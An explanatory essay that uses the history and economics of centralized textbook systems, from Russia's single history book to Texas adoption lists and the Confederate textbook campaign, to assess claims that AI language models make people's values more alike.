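# What centralized textbook and curriculum systems reveal about AI models making values more alike

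## Centralized textbooks, AI models and what it means for values to become more alike

In a centralized curriculum system, one authority decides what all schools teach or which textbooks they may use. Governments have run such systems for more than a century, often openly aiming to give children a common outlook, and researchers have tried to measure how far they succeeded. AI language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it, are a much newer shared source of information, and more than a billion people now use them. Because a few companies supply most of these models, some researchers expect users to write and think alike and perhaps end up with the same values.

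The textbook record is an obvious source of evidence because so many people learned from the same pages. It has to be used with some care, because governments control textbooks in quite different ways and people can become more alike in one respect while staying as different as ever in another.

### Who decides which textbook a school uses

*Textbook approval systems and the Program for International Assessment (PISA) results* (Wilkens, 2011) classifies countries by criteria from an earlier typology by Repoussi and Tutiaux-Guillon. The criteria are whether the state approves textbooks, whether it approves only one per subject, and, if it approves several, whether schools must choose from the list or can treat it as a recommendation. None of the 32 countries classified still had a single approved book per subject. Serbia had given up strong state control in 2004.

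Russia has since moved toward single textbooks. Its high schools have taught history from one book since 2023, and the lead author, Vladimir Medinsky, is an aide to President Putin. All schools were due to switch to the same series from September 2026, beginning in fifth grade, according to Meduza's *How Russia’s school history lessons are reframing Stalin, Gorbachev, and the war* (2026). Vladislav Kononov, the official who runs the project, told the newspaper Kommersant that a single textbook lays the foundation for "a shared civic identity", and compared an alternative history book to an alternative multiplication table. He also said that pupils who do not learn the names of the book's heroes from the war in Ukraine will fail the national test for university entrance. The Moscow Times' *Russia to introduce standardized school textbooks promoting patriotism and traditional values* (2026)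 reports that the government plans to standardize materials in every subject, with language and literature books for the two highest grades due by September 2027. China, which Wilkens listed in 2011 among the countries with several approved books, now requires all primary and middle schools to use unified materials for Chinese language, history and politics, according to the news site Sixth Tone.

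Japan allows a choice among officially approved textbooks. From 1904 the state designated the textbooks for elementary schools, but a 1947 law replaced this with authorization, according to *Textbooks*, a page by the Japanese education ministry (MEXT). Private publishers now write books to fit the national courses of study, an advisory council examines each one, and the minister authorizes or rejects it. Several books for the same subject usually pass. The local board of education chooses one for its public schools, while principals choose for private and national schools (MEXT's *Procedures up to the Use of Textbooks*). Schools must use an authorized book, which limits the choice. The Nippon.com article *Japan’s Textbook Screening and History Textbook Controversies* describes a standing conflict between a ministry that wants uniformity and publishers who want variety.

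In the United States, states and local districts decide on curricula, and some states, called adoption states, keep an official list of approved textbooks. Texas had 333 programs on its list in December 2025, according to the Texas Education Agency's *SBOE Approved and Proposed Rejected Instructional Materials List* (2025). The state steers districts mainly with money, giving them $40 per student to spend on listed materials. Districts may use other funds to buy programs that the state board reviewed but neither approved nor rejected. Rejected programs are off limits from the 2026–27 school year. In June 2026 the board went further and approved a list of works, including Bible passages and *Charlotte's Web*, as required reading for all of the state's more than 5 million public school students, with a staggered start in 2030 (CBS News, *Texas board approves adding Bible stories to required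 reading*). Such decisions can matter outside Texas because the large publishers write for a national market (Adukia and Harrison, *Separation of Church and State Curricula*, 2026).

The Dutch constitution guarantees schools the freedom to choose teaching material, as the Dutch Inspectorate of Education's *The Dutch educational system* explains, although the state sets out what pupils should know by the end. Even with this freedom, 82% of Dutch secondary teachers relied mainly or entirely on textbooks in a 2010–11 survey that Wilkens cites, and only 4% used nothing but their own materials.

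These categories are not clear-cut. Wilkens puts France among the countries where schools must choose from an approved list, while PIRLS 2016's *Process for approving language and reading instructional materials*, part of an international survey of reading, records no approval process there. A country can also control one subject tightly and another hardly at all. For a graded measure, researchers can use V-Dem's *Varieties of Indoctrination*, a dataset in which 760 experts rate, among other things, how centralized education was in 160 countries between 1945 and 2021.

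### How a language model is made, and who supplies it

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it still answers requests poorly. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Next comes preference training, in which human or automated raters typically compare two answers to the same request, and the model is trained to give answers of the kind they prefer.

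Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that uniformity enters at the start of training, because next-token prediction favors common continuations over rare ones. Whether models' answers are more uniform than people's is an empirical question. Preference training is at least as interesting for a comparison with textbooks, because it lets a company decide, through its choice of raters and its instructions to them, what a good answer to a contested question looks like.

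A few companies make that decision for most users. Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that by June 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users but less than half of the market for the first time. The analytics firm Sensor Tower put its share at 46.4%, against 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude, with every other provider under 5%, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), an article on a Russian news site. Together the three had about 84% of the market. The shares are proportional to the user counts in the same article (1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million), so a person who uses two assistants is probably counted twice.

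Chatbot use looks more concentrated when measured by sessions. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite estimated ChatGPT's share at more than 81% of all web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. Both estimates can be right if ChatGPT's users come back more often than users of the other chatbots. Sessions are probably the better guide to influence on what people think, since an app that someone rarely opens has little chance to change their mind.

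### Alike in words, in attitudes or in values

Homogenization means that the differences between people or texts shrink. The literature covers at least three kinds of difference.

People may become more alike in how they express themselves, in their attitudes or in how they rank values. If a hundred job applicants use the same model to polish their letters, the letters can become more similar in vocabulary and structure without the applicants themselves becoming more alike. An attitude is a view about one particular object, such as a government, a policy or a group. A value is a general goal, such as security or achievement, that guides choices across many situations. Nearly everyone thinks security and achievement are good, so people differ mostly in which they put first.

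None of these implies the others. Two voters can share a favorable attitude toward a new airport without sharing a ranking of values, if one wants it for the sake of jobs and the other for national defense. Two people who both put security first can disagree about a nuclear power station, because one thinks it protects the energy supply and the other thinks it endangers the town.

A study of China's textbook reform shows how values, attitudes and behavior differ in practice. Chinese provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had studied the old books and some the new. The education ministry had set out an aim about values in 2001, writing that schooling should give students the right outlook on the world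 and on life, along with "a correct value system". The researchers mostly asked about attitudes, such as how far students trusted officials, how democratic they thought China was and what they thought of free markets. They treated behavior, such as voting or buying stocks, separately.

The researchers also had to rule out that they were measuring only what students said, and not what they believed. Students who have crammed for an exam know which answer the state considers correct and can give it without believing it. Cantoni and colleagues therefore wrote questions that did not look like exam questions, and they report that the pattern of answers did not suggest students were reciting the correct ones. Their results are good evidence about attitudes, but much weaker evidence about whether a student came to rank order above liberty.

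Work on AI models tends not to distinguish between these outcomes. Sourati and colleagues divide human diversity into language, perspective and reasoning, and "perspective" covers both beliefs and values. Under that heading they discuss an experiment on people's opinions of social media and an analysis of essays about subjects such as food. Neither shows how the writers rank their values.

### A shift in the average and a fall in spread

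A second mistake is to confuse homogenization with a mean shift. A mean shift is a change in a group's average view, while homogenization is a fall in spread, which is how far individuals' views or texts lie from one another or from the group's average. Either can happen without the other. If every student in a country moves up half a point on a five-point scale of trust in government, the average rises by half a point, but the students are as far apart as before. Conversely, strong supporters and strong opponents may both drift toward the middle, becoming more alike while the average stays the same.

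Studies of persuasion often report a number called the persuasion rate, the share of people not already holding a view who come to hold it because of a message. Write p for the share who hold the view beforehand and f for the persuasion rate. The people still open to persuasion make up 1 − p of the population, and the message wins over a fraction f of them, so the new share is

p' = p + f(1 − p).

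A researcher who knows both shares can solve for f = (p' − p)/(1 − p). This simple form assumes that everyone receives the message and that nobody abandons the view because of it.

Suppose that a national textbook persuades a fraction f = 25% of the people who don't already hold some view, and that it reaches two regions of equal size. In the first region, 40% already hold the view, so the textbook persuades a quarter of the other 60%, which adds 15 points. In the second, 80% already hold it, so a quarter of the remaining 20% adds only 5 points. The table compares these regions with another pair, where the view starts out rare.

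| | Regions starting at 40% and 80% | Regions starting at 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares after the textbook | 55% and 85% | 32.5% and 47.5% |
| Gap between the regions | from 40 to 30 points | from 20 to 15 points |
| Share in both regions together | from 60% to 70% | from 20% to 40% |
| Variance of both regions together | from 0.24 to 0.21 | from 0.16 to 0.24 |

The gap between regions shrinks by a quarter in both pairs. Subtracting one region's formula from the other's shows that the new gap is always (1 − f) times the old one if f is the same in both regions.

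Overall disagreement does not change in step with the gap. The last row measures it by the variance, p(1 − p), where p is now the share in the two regions together. The variance is zero when everyone agrees and peaks at 0.25 when the population is evenly split. Twice the variance is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. That chance falls from 48% to 42% where the view was already common, because converts join the majority. It rises from 32% to 48% where the view was rare, because converts leave the majority and bring the population closer to an even split. Disagreement grows whenever the shares before and after conversion, p and p', add up to less than 1. With f = 25%, that means a starting share below about 43%.

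The increase in disagreement may not last. If the textbook persuaded another quarter of those not yet persuaded each year, disagreement across the regions that began at 10% and 30% would be higher than at the start for four years, and lower from the fifth. Surveys in the second and sixth years would therefore support opposite conclusions about the textbook's effect.

A study that reports only a shift in the mean therefore cannot show homogenization. In the table, disagreement increases in the case with a 20-point shift and decreases in the case with a 10-point shift. If the study also reports the starting share, readers can calculate the overall variance of a yes-or-no answer, but not the gap between regions. On a graded scale, such as trust rated from one to five, readers cannot know even the overall variance unless the study reports it.

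Persuasion can also drive groups apart if they do not all get the same message. At a persuasion rate of 25%, a textbook that reaches only the region at 80% raises that region's share to 85%, and the gap with the region at 40% widens from 40 points to 45. If the region at 40% then gets a rival book that argues the opposite case at the same persuasion rate, a quarter of those who held the view there drop it. Its share falls to 30%, and the gap grows to 55 points.

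The same caution applies to experiments with AI models. Sourati and colleagues' evidence for homogenization includes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people wrote with the help of a deliberately slanted model and afterwards gave survey answers closer to its slant. This is a shift in the average opinion. The spread of opinions may also have narrowed, but testing that would require comparing how widely opinions varied among people who wrote with the model and similar people who wrote without it.

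## Four views of what the textbook record says about AI models

People draw four lessons from the history of common textbooks. Some warn that whoever writes a common text shapes what its readers believe. Others doubt that readers are so easily influenced. A third group welcomes some convergence, and a fourth traces uniformity to purchasing rules, costs and incentives that people can change. Most of the writers below discussed either schools or AI, so applying the textbook record to AI models often means combining separate arguments.

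### The warning: a common text shapes its readers

In *Chapter 2 from Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, reprinted from a book that appeared in English in 1970, the Brazilian educator Freire (2009) describes the "banking" concept of education. The teacher deposits finished content, whether facts or values, and the students store it. The harder students work at storing it, the less they develop the critical awareness needed to question it, and they end up adapting to the world as those in power have arranged it. Freire objects to the method as much as to the message, so a more balanced textbook would not satisfy him. He also criticizes revolutionary governments that deposit their own slogans in the same way.

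In *Schooling in Capitalist America*, the economists Bowles and Gintis (1976) emphasize how schools treat students. According to their "correspondence principle", relations at school mirror relations at work. Orders pass from administrators to teachers to students. Students work for grades much as employees work for pay, and neither group controls what it does. But schools prepare students for different jobs. Vocational tracks stress following rules, while college tracks expect students to absorb the norms and supervise themselves. On this account, a school system can serve those in power while making the children of different classes *less* alike, even if they all read the same civics book.

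For AI models, Sourati and colleagues give the fullest version of the warning. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A few similar models write and reason for a very large number of people.
2. The models' output favors common patterns and the outlook of wealthy, English-speaking populations.
3. People who work with this output take over some of its wording and framing.
4. Their writing then enters public discussion and the training data of later models, which narrows the next round.
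5. Expression and thought will therefore converge unless someone intervenes.

They add a political worry, which is that the companies in control could steer perspectives on purpose.

Sourati and colleagues base their concern partly on John Stuart Mill's view that people come to understand a subject by hearing every variety of opinion on it. They also cite research in which groups whose members reason in different ways outperform groups of the most able individuals. This is a good argument for variety in methods but a weaker one for variety in values, because a team may benefit from having several ways to solve a problem without benefiting from a dispute over whether the problem is worth solving.

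Sourati and colleagues grant that schools and books also promoted uniformity. They think language models differ from these because students have to absorb what a school teaches and fit it to what they already know, which produces varied ways of thinking, while a model can do the reasoning and writing for the user. But models could have less effect than schools on people's values, since users who never absorb the content may keep their own opinions.

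Priyanshu and Vijay (2024), in *The Silent Curriculum*, apply the warning to children. Their "silent curriculum" is what models teach implicitly, such as which sorts of people become surgeons. They suggest that different companies' models have a similar outlook because their training data, fine-tuning and safety rules are similar, and they don't assume that anyone planned this.

To test this, they used two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. Each model first listed ethnic groups and 20 typical occupations for each group. It then wrote stories of under 100 words about a child who grows up to succeed in one of these occupations. The researchers did not mention the child's ethnicity in the prompt, and they asked for unusual names and a wide range of places. Both models still named most of their heroes Sophie or Lily. When the researchers specified a boy, the names became much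 more varied, but stereotypes remained. In LLaMA's stories the software engineer was often Arjun from Bangalore, and the robotics engineer was Hiro from Tokyo.

Each model then labeled the ethnicity of its own characters, once from their names and once from the countries in the stories. Priyanshu and Vijay compared the two models' patterns using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two lists of counts have nothing in common and 1 when their proportions are identical. The similarity was 0.86 for names and 0.87 for countries.

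These numbers are less impressive than they look, because cosine similarity can be high even when two distributions differ substantially. If one storyteller divides characters equally among four ethnic groups and another divides them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the cosine similarity is 0.91, even though the second storyteller picks one group four times as often as another. The study also had no human storytellers for comparison, and no children read the stories. It illustrates how a silent curriculum could arise, but it is weak evidence that one exists and no evidence about its effect on children.

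Models may also reach children through their teachers. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that teaching materials written by models are more uniform than those written by people. It argues that teachers who rely on model-written materials get less practice in the judgment that ambitious teaching requires. If that is right, models are starting to serve as the textbook in some classrooms.

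### Limited influence: people select and resist

Children also learn from their parents, who may work against the textbook. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, built a mathematical model in which differences survive for this reason. People have one of two traits, *a* or *b*, which might be different attitudes to risk. Let q be the share with trait *a*. A parent with trait *a* passes it on directly with probability d_a. If this fails, the child copies someone chosen at random, who has trait *a* with probability q. The chance that this parent's child ends up with trait *a* is therefore

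d_a + (1 − d_a)q.

Combining this with the same calculation for *b* families gives the speed at which q changes:

q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b).

If d_a and d_b were fixed, the group with the higher success rate would eventually take over. But Bisin and Verdier assume that parents want children who share their own trait, and they study cases in which parents try less hard when their children are likely to pick up the trait from the surrounding society anyway. Parents in a small minority then try harder than parents in the majority. Bisin and Verdier prove that under these conditions a mixed population stays mixed and settles at the same balance whatever its starting proportions. In the simplest case, d_a = 1 − q and d_b = q, the balance is half and half.

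Their model has no textbook, but adding one is easy. The example starts at the half-and-half balance, where every parent passes on their own trait 50% of the time. A new national textbook promotes trait *a*, and half of the children whose parents fail to pass on their own trait adopt *a* from the textbook. The other half still copy someone at random. A child whose parent fails now has a 75% chance of acquiring trait *a*, up from 50%. The effect on the next generation depends on whether parents react to that change.

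| | Before the textbook | Textbook, parents do not react | Textbook, parents react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of *a* parents | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Success rate of *b* parents | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Children of *a* parents with trait *a* | 75% | 87.5% | 81.25% |
| Children of *b* parents with trait *a* | 25% | 37.5% | 18.75% |
| All children with trait *a* | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |

If parents never react, the share with trait *a* keeps rising toward 100% over the generations, as the warning predicts. If they react fully, *a* parents leave more of the work to the school and *b* parents work harder. The textbook then has no effect on the overall share, but it widens the gap between children from the two kinds of family from 50 points to 62.5. The textbook's effect on the share cancels exactly because of the simple formula for parents' effort, and a weaker reaction would cancel only part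 of it.

The argument holds only if parents know and care what their children are learning. Parents can check a textbook more easily than a child's conversations with a chatbot. Adult users have no parent to push back on their behalf, so the case for limited influence also depends on people pushing back for themselves.

In *Not Always a Panacea*, Hong and Lyu suggest one such route, arguing that a sharp change in a history curriculum can make students curious about the question it was meant to settle. Taiwan's 2006 reform aimed to strengthen Taiwanese identity, but the students who studied the new curriculum had stronger Taiwanese and Chinese identities afterward. Hong and Lyu attribute this mainly to students seeking out more information about both. Freire also expected some resistance, because contradictions in what teachers "deposit" in passive students may eventually turn those students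 against their teaching.

Early research on American schools also gave reason for doubt. In *Political Socialization and the High School Civics Curriculum in the United States*, Langton and Jennings (1968) examined whether civics courses were related to students' political attitudes and behavior. According to a summary in *Civic Education and the Development of Participatory Norms*, they used a national sample and found that the courses did little, if anything, to raise civic engagement or political participation. This is evidence against the idea that schools can easily produce active citizens. It is weaker evidence about textbooks, because comparing students who did and did not take a course cannot show what a course with different content would have done.

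*Don't Panic (Yet)*, by the communication researchers Simon and Altay (2025), argues that observers overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. The large effects many people predicted for 2024 did not appear, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. Simon briefly explains why in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*: deeply held political views are hard to shift, people are skeptical of political messages, and a message must compete for attention before it can persuade anyone. He also notes that participants in a prominent experiment on AI persuasion were paid to talk to the models, which leaves open what people would do unpaid.

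These are good reasons to doubt that a campaign can use AI to swing an election, but they are less convincing against the slower influence that Sourati and colleagues describe. A user who asks a chatbot for help has already given it attention, and may not be on guard, because asking for a cover letter or a news summary does not feel political. The 2024 elections also came before much of the growth in AI use, so they cannot show what years of daily reliance will do.

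### Common ground: some convergence is a public good

Defenders of a common curriculum can accept much of the warning's account of how schools work without being alarmed by it. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that people form a community through what they have in common, including aims, beliefs and knowledge. Public schools brought together children of different religions and customs, and common subject matter gave them a wider view than any group would have had on its own. Ernest Gellner, a theorist of nationalism, made an economic argument in *Nations and Nationalism* (1983). Workers in an industrial economy change jobs and deal with strangers, so they need a standardized language and a shared basic training, which families and villages cannot supply on their own.

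One argument for a common text is that people who live under the same laws need some shared language, facts and rules for settling disputes. Everyone benefits when these are widespread, but no family has much reason to provide them for the rest of the country. A common curriculum can provide them. On this view, some convergence is worth having, and people should ask what students are converging on before they object to it.

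Even some who worry about uniformity accept part of this. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against dialect speakers. Adukia and Harrison warn that more public money for private schools could make students' beliefs diverge in the long run, unless it comes with curricular standards or other shared expectations about content.

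AI models might serve the same purpose. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues describe a model that uses group members' written views to draft statements for the group to endorse, and they report that groups were less divided after using it. These statements start from the views of the people they will affect, whereas a national textbook usually starts from the view of a ministry or a publisher. That makes this kind of convergence more attractive, although someone still has to design the system and choose the question.

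But a government can defend almost any textbook in these terms. The Russian official in charge of the single history textbook also spoke of a shared civic identity. Hong and Lyu connect Taiwan's reform to research by Alesina, Giuliano and Reich, who argue that rulers use nationalist education in response to threats, which need not threaten anyone else. Dewey offers a useful test. He judged a group by how many and how varied its members' consciously shared interests are, and by how freely it deals with other groups. A criminal gang does badly on both counts because its members share little beyond plunder and have to keep apart from everyone else. A textbook that unites students by cutting them off from outside views would fail the second part of the test.

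### Institutions: rules and incentives produce uniformity

Adukia and Harrison found that public school textbooks in Texas and California are fairly similar, though the two states are often thought of as political opposites. Their explanation is that separate versions cost money, so a national publisher can save by writing one book that meets several states' standards, even if no one wants uniformity. Publishers for conservative Christian schools face fewer rules and serve buyers with more distinct tastes, and their books differ much more from the public school ones.

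On this view, textbooks are uniform because of the way people buy and regulate them, so changing those arrangements would change the books. Looser standards or cheaper customization should allow more variety, while attaching standards to public funding should reduce it. A reformer therefore has to decide which differences are worth protecting.

Sourati and colleagues make much of the corresponding argument about AI, though they are among those giving the warning. Developers train and test models for accuracy, helpfulness and other measurable qualities, and give less attention to whether a model reasons in varied ways. This incentive can produce uniform answers without any editor choosing them. Researchers have tried to change it by training models on several good answers to the same request, or by giving rare but good answers more weight in preference training. Grimmett, writing for the University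 of Southern California, reports that Sourati and colleagues also want developers to put more real-world diversity into the training data.

It is uncertain how far redesign can go. Sourati and colleagues caution that a model's first stage of training may limit later attempts to diversify it, and that pushing it too far from familiar patterns may lead it to produce more false statements. *The Silent Curriculum* offers a small reason for optimism, since specifying a boy was enough to get names other than Sophie and Lily. But the stereotypes remained, so varied names are poor evidence that a model's outlook is varied.

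Separate versions also cost less to make for AI models than for textbooks. A publisher has to edit and print each version of a book, whereas a provider can change a model's answers with a written instruction. If models still give everyone similar answers, cost is unlikely to be the main reason, and researchers would have to look at how developers train models and what users want.

### Where the views fit together and where they part

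Much of the disagreement disappears because the views are about different steps. The institutional view explains why texts become alike. The warning is mostly about how such texts affect readers, so both can be true. Someone who believes textbooks have limited influence can also fully accept the institutional view, and think that publishers produce nearly identical books that students largely ignore.

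The warning and the case for common ground both depend on the claim that a common text can bring people's outlooks closer together. They differ over whether this is good, and the answer can vary with the subject. Someone might want a country to agree on how to count votes but keep disagreeing about religion. Strong evidence that textbooks have limited influence would weaken both views, because indoctrination and nation-building both require that influence.

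Five questions remain on which the views do part, and evidence can help with all of them.

1. **Does central supply make content uniform?** The institutional view says that this depends on rules, costs and buyers. If books stay varied under a single authority, or become alike without one, counting suppliers will be a poor guide to either textbooks or models.
2. **How far does content change beliefs?** The warning needs effects large enough to matter outside an exam or an experiment. The case for limited influence does not need them to be zero, but it does need parents, prior views or other sources to offset most of them.
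3. **Do people become more alike, and do they stay so?** A shift in average attitudes does not settle this, and any effect of a curriculum can fade after students leave school.
4. **Do models resemble textbooks in the ways that matter?** Textbooks come with teachers, exams and years of compulsory attendance. Models answer privately and on request, and can do the user's thinking as well as inform it. These differences could make their influence weaker or stronger.
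5. **Which safeguards work?** More suppliers help only if they offer different content and people use it. Rules for balance help only if someone can tell what balance is, and Freire would add that even balanced content does little good if people merely store it.

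## Do a few publishers and large buyers make textbooks alike?

A large buyer can make textbooks more alike in its own schools and less like those used elsewhere. Southern US states did this in the early twentieth century. Texas and California have the buying power to do the same today, yet the elementary textbooks that Adukia and Harrison compared are fairly similar.

### The Confederate campaign for approved textbooks

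After the Civil War, Southern states began to take textbook purchasing away from local school boards, partly to keep out ideas they saw as a threat to Southern culture and their view of history. Education Week (1999), citing the education scholar Michael Apple, traced the American system of state adoption to these decisions. It counted 22 adoption states at the time.

State purchasing gave pressure groups a single target. One of the most effective groups was the United Daughters of the Confederacy (UDC), whose members were women descended from people who had served the Confederacy. It promoted the "Lost Cause", the false view that the South had not fought the Civil War for slavery and that slaves had been content. In North Carolina, the UDC at first had to persuade school systems one by one. By 1906 a state textbook commission made most of the choices, so the UDC could concentrate on the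 commission, according to Facing South's *Twisted Sources* (2019). The governor promised to appoint only people loyal to the Lost Cause. By 1916 the UDC was sending the commission its own reviews of history books.

In 1919 Mildred Lewis Rutherford, formerly the UDC's national historian, turned its demands into a checklist, *A Measuring Rod to Test Text Books, and Reference Books*. She told textbook committees to reject any book that called Confederate soldiers traitors, described slaveholders as cruel or said that the South "fought to hold her slaves". They were not to reject a book just because it did not mention someone's grandfather, but they were to refuse one if the publisher had only promised to fix it. The UDC had once endorsed a series of novels on such a promise, and the changes never came. The Library of Virginia notes that most of the people Rutherford quoted in support were Northerners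 and none were Black, and says that her criteria became the standard for history textbooks across the South for decades.

A dispute in North Carolina shows how the pressure worked. In early 1920 the state's commission approved *American History* by David Muzzey, who named slavery as the cause of the Civil War. The state superintendent tried to calm the UDC by requiring edits, but the group wanted the book banned and campaigned for two years. When the publisher's contract ran out in 1922, the commission did not renew it.

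Facing South reports that national publishers often produced one version of a textbook for the South and another for everyone else, and Emerging Civil War's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2026) also describes sanitized "southern editions". But K-12 Dive reports that the education researcher Chara Bohan found Lost Cause content gradually moved into Northern schoolbooks too, partly because Northern publishers were competing for Southern adoptions. Both findings can be true, because a publisher could use a softened passage everywhere if Northern buyers didn't mind it, and needed a second edition only if they did.

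The regional difference lasted a long time. In *How Southern Politicians Reformed Textbooks to Resist Civil Rights Demands*, Paglayan compared state-approved history books from around 1955 and 1975 in Alabama, Indiana and California. Books outside the South came to reflect the demands of Black activists better, while racist content persisted in Southern books. Mississippi's public schools used only Lost Cause books until 1980, when a federal court forced the state to adopt a history textbook that state reviewers had rejected 5–2 along racial lines.

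### Large states and the national edition

By the late twentieth century, critics worried less about separate Southern editions than about Texas shaping the books that everyone used. Education Week (2010) reported that Texas was the second-largest textbook market, after California, and one of 20 adoption states. Gilbert Sewall of the American Textbook Council, a research group, told the newspaper that publishers wanted to use as much of the Texas edition as possible nationwide.

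The Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, argued in 2004 that adoption should end. It said the system distorts the market and tempts extremist groups to take over the curriculum, and it wanted schools, districts or even individual teachers to choose instead. But if national publishers wrote one book for everyone anyway, letting each teacher choose might not add much variety. Measuring how similar the books were required comparing a large number of them.

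### What 261 textbooks contain

Adukia and Harrison made such a comparison for elementary schools. They digitized 80 textbooks from California, 96 from Texas and 85 from three conservative Christian publishers: Abeka, Bob Jones University Press and Accelerated Christian Education. The books covered reading, science and social studies in third and fifth grade, and schools used them at various times between 1980 and 2022. Together, the books had about 88,000 pages and 16 million words.

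The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 list up to ten topics and ten values for each page. To check the labels, they showed people a sample of pages with some of GPT-4's labels and some decoys from elsewhere in the same book. Three people judged each page, and their most common answer matched GPT-4's for 89% of the topics and 80% of the values. The three also agreed with each other less often about values, so the figures for values are less certain.

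Adukia and Harrison compared the overall content of pages using embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, in this case 300, so that texts with similar wording and context have similar lists. They also made embeddings of picture descriptions written by Google's Gemini model.

In every decade, Texas and California books were more similar to each other than either was to the religious publishers' books. Some pairs were almost identical, as one would expect if publishers reused the same text. On pages about a contested topic, such as slavery, immigration or climate change, Adukia and Harrison found no statistically significant difference between the two states.

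This does not prove there was no difference. Evolution, for example, came up on fewer than 100 pages in each collection, too few for a reliable comparison. The researchers read those pages themselves and found that the California books mentioned Charles Darwin and the Big Bang, while the Texas books discussed natural selection without mentioning either. In an earlier version of their paper, Adukia and Harrison reported "few meaningful differences" between the two states' books. In the 2026 version, they instead describe "substantial similarity", which fits the evidence better.

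The religious publishers' books stand out in the share of pages that convey certain values:

| Share of pages with | California | Texas | Religious publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values, reading | 0.4% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Religious values, science | about 0% | about 0% | 2.1% |
| Religious values, social studies | 5.6% | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Character values, reading | 59% | 55% | 71% |

California's social studies books have more pages with religious values than Texas's do, but the category includes religious tolerance and diversity, so the California books are not necessarily more religious. Public school books mostly mention religion when they cover the colonies and the nation's founding. Religious publishers' books discuss prayer, sin and heaven, and some of their science passages present evolution as false.

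The religious publishers' books also put more weight on obedience and much less on critical thinking. The publishers sell to private schools and homeschooling families, outside the public school standards, and the books match these customers' views fairly well. In a long-running national survey, people who attended services every week were more likely than people in Texas or California to say that obedience is the most important thing to teach a child. Just three companies made all 85 of the religious books, so having few suppliers does not by itself make content uniform. Whether the suppliers serve the same buyers under the same rules matters more.

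### Why publishers put the same topics in different states' books

Adukia and Harrison explain the similarity of public school books with a model that combines competition, costs and state standards.

The argument about competition goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling. Suppose history books sit on a line from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). Schools' preferences are spread evenly along the line, all books cost the same, and each school buys the book closest to its own position. If one publisher's book is at 30 and another's is at 60, schools below 45 buy the first and the rest buy the second, so the second publisher gets 55% of the sales. If the first publisher moves its book to 59, it wins every school below 59.5, which gives the other publisher a reason to move too. The only stable outcome is for both books to be at 50, the position of the middle buyer, because neither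 publisher can then gain by moving. Schools at 10 and 90 would prefer books closer to their own positions, but neither publisher has a reason to write them.

This argument works for two publishers. With three, the one in the middle loses buyers to rivals on both sides and does better by moving to one side, so the publishers never reach stable positions. Adukia and Harrison treat the argument as a rough intuition, and their model relies more on costs and standards.

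Large publishers start with a national edition. Making a version for one state has a fixed cost, F, and a publisher pays it only if the extra sales are worth it. Each state *g* also has a set of required topics, R_g, and a set of topics that it bans or effectively disallows, B_g. If A_g is the set of topics in the edition for that state, the publisher can sell it there only if

R_g ⊆ A_g and A_g ∩ B_g = ∅.

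In words, the edition must include everything the state requires and nothing it bans. When state editions are expensive, the publisher tries to meet as many requirements as possible in the national edition, A. If they are expensive enough, A will include at least

(∪R_g) \ (∪B_g).

Adukia and Harrison call this the "safe union". It consists of every topic that at least one state requires and no state bans. Suppose there are three states with these rules:

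| State | Requires | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| X | The Constitution, labor unions, gay rights | Nothing |
| Y | The Constitution, cattle ranching | Gay rights |
| Z | The Constitution | Nothing |

The states require four topics between them. Y bans one of these, gay rights, so the national edition covers the Constitution, labor unions and cattle ranching. Y and Z can both use it. This edition creates spillovers. Students in Z will read about unions and ranching although Z requires neither, and students in Y will read about unions because X requires the topic.

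X can't use the national edition because it leaves out gay rights, a topic X requires. If a separate edition costs $2 million and would earn $5 million in X before that cost, the publisher will make one. Now suppose some schools in Z also want their books to cover gay rights, but a special edition for Z would earn only an extra $500,000 before the same cost. The publisher won't make it, so Y's ban has kept the topic out of Z's books as well. Adukia and Harrison call this a "chilling" effect. If an edition cost only $400,000, Z would get its own version and the three states' books would differ more.

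Y's ban has a chilling effect on Z only if publishers offer smaller states only the national edition, which may not be true. Once the edition for X exists, the publisher could also sell it in Z at little extra cost, and Z's rules don't prevent this.

### What happened when one state changed its standards

If the model is right, a change in one state's standards should also show up in other states' books. Adukia and Harrison tested this with Texas and California. For each subject, they found a period in which only one of the two states revised its standards and both later adopted new books. They then listed the words in the revised standards that had not appeared in either state's earlier standards. There were about 250 such words for social studies (including "abolitionist", "capitalism" and "urban"), 550 for reading and 800 for science. They measured how much more often these words appeared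 in each state's books after the state next adopted new books.

| | Gain per 1,000 words in the state that revised its standards | Gain per 1,000 words in the other state |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Reading | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| Science | 24.4 | 2.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Social studies | 4.2 | 2.7 |

In every subject, a state's standards affected its own books most, but the margin was much smaller in social studies. The spillover to other states' books was about a seventh of the direct effect across all subjects and almost two-thirds in social studies.

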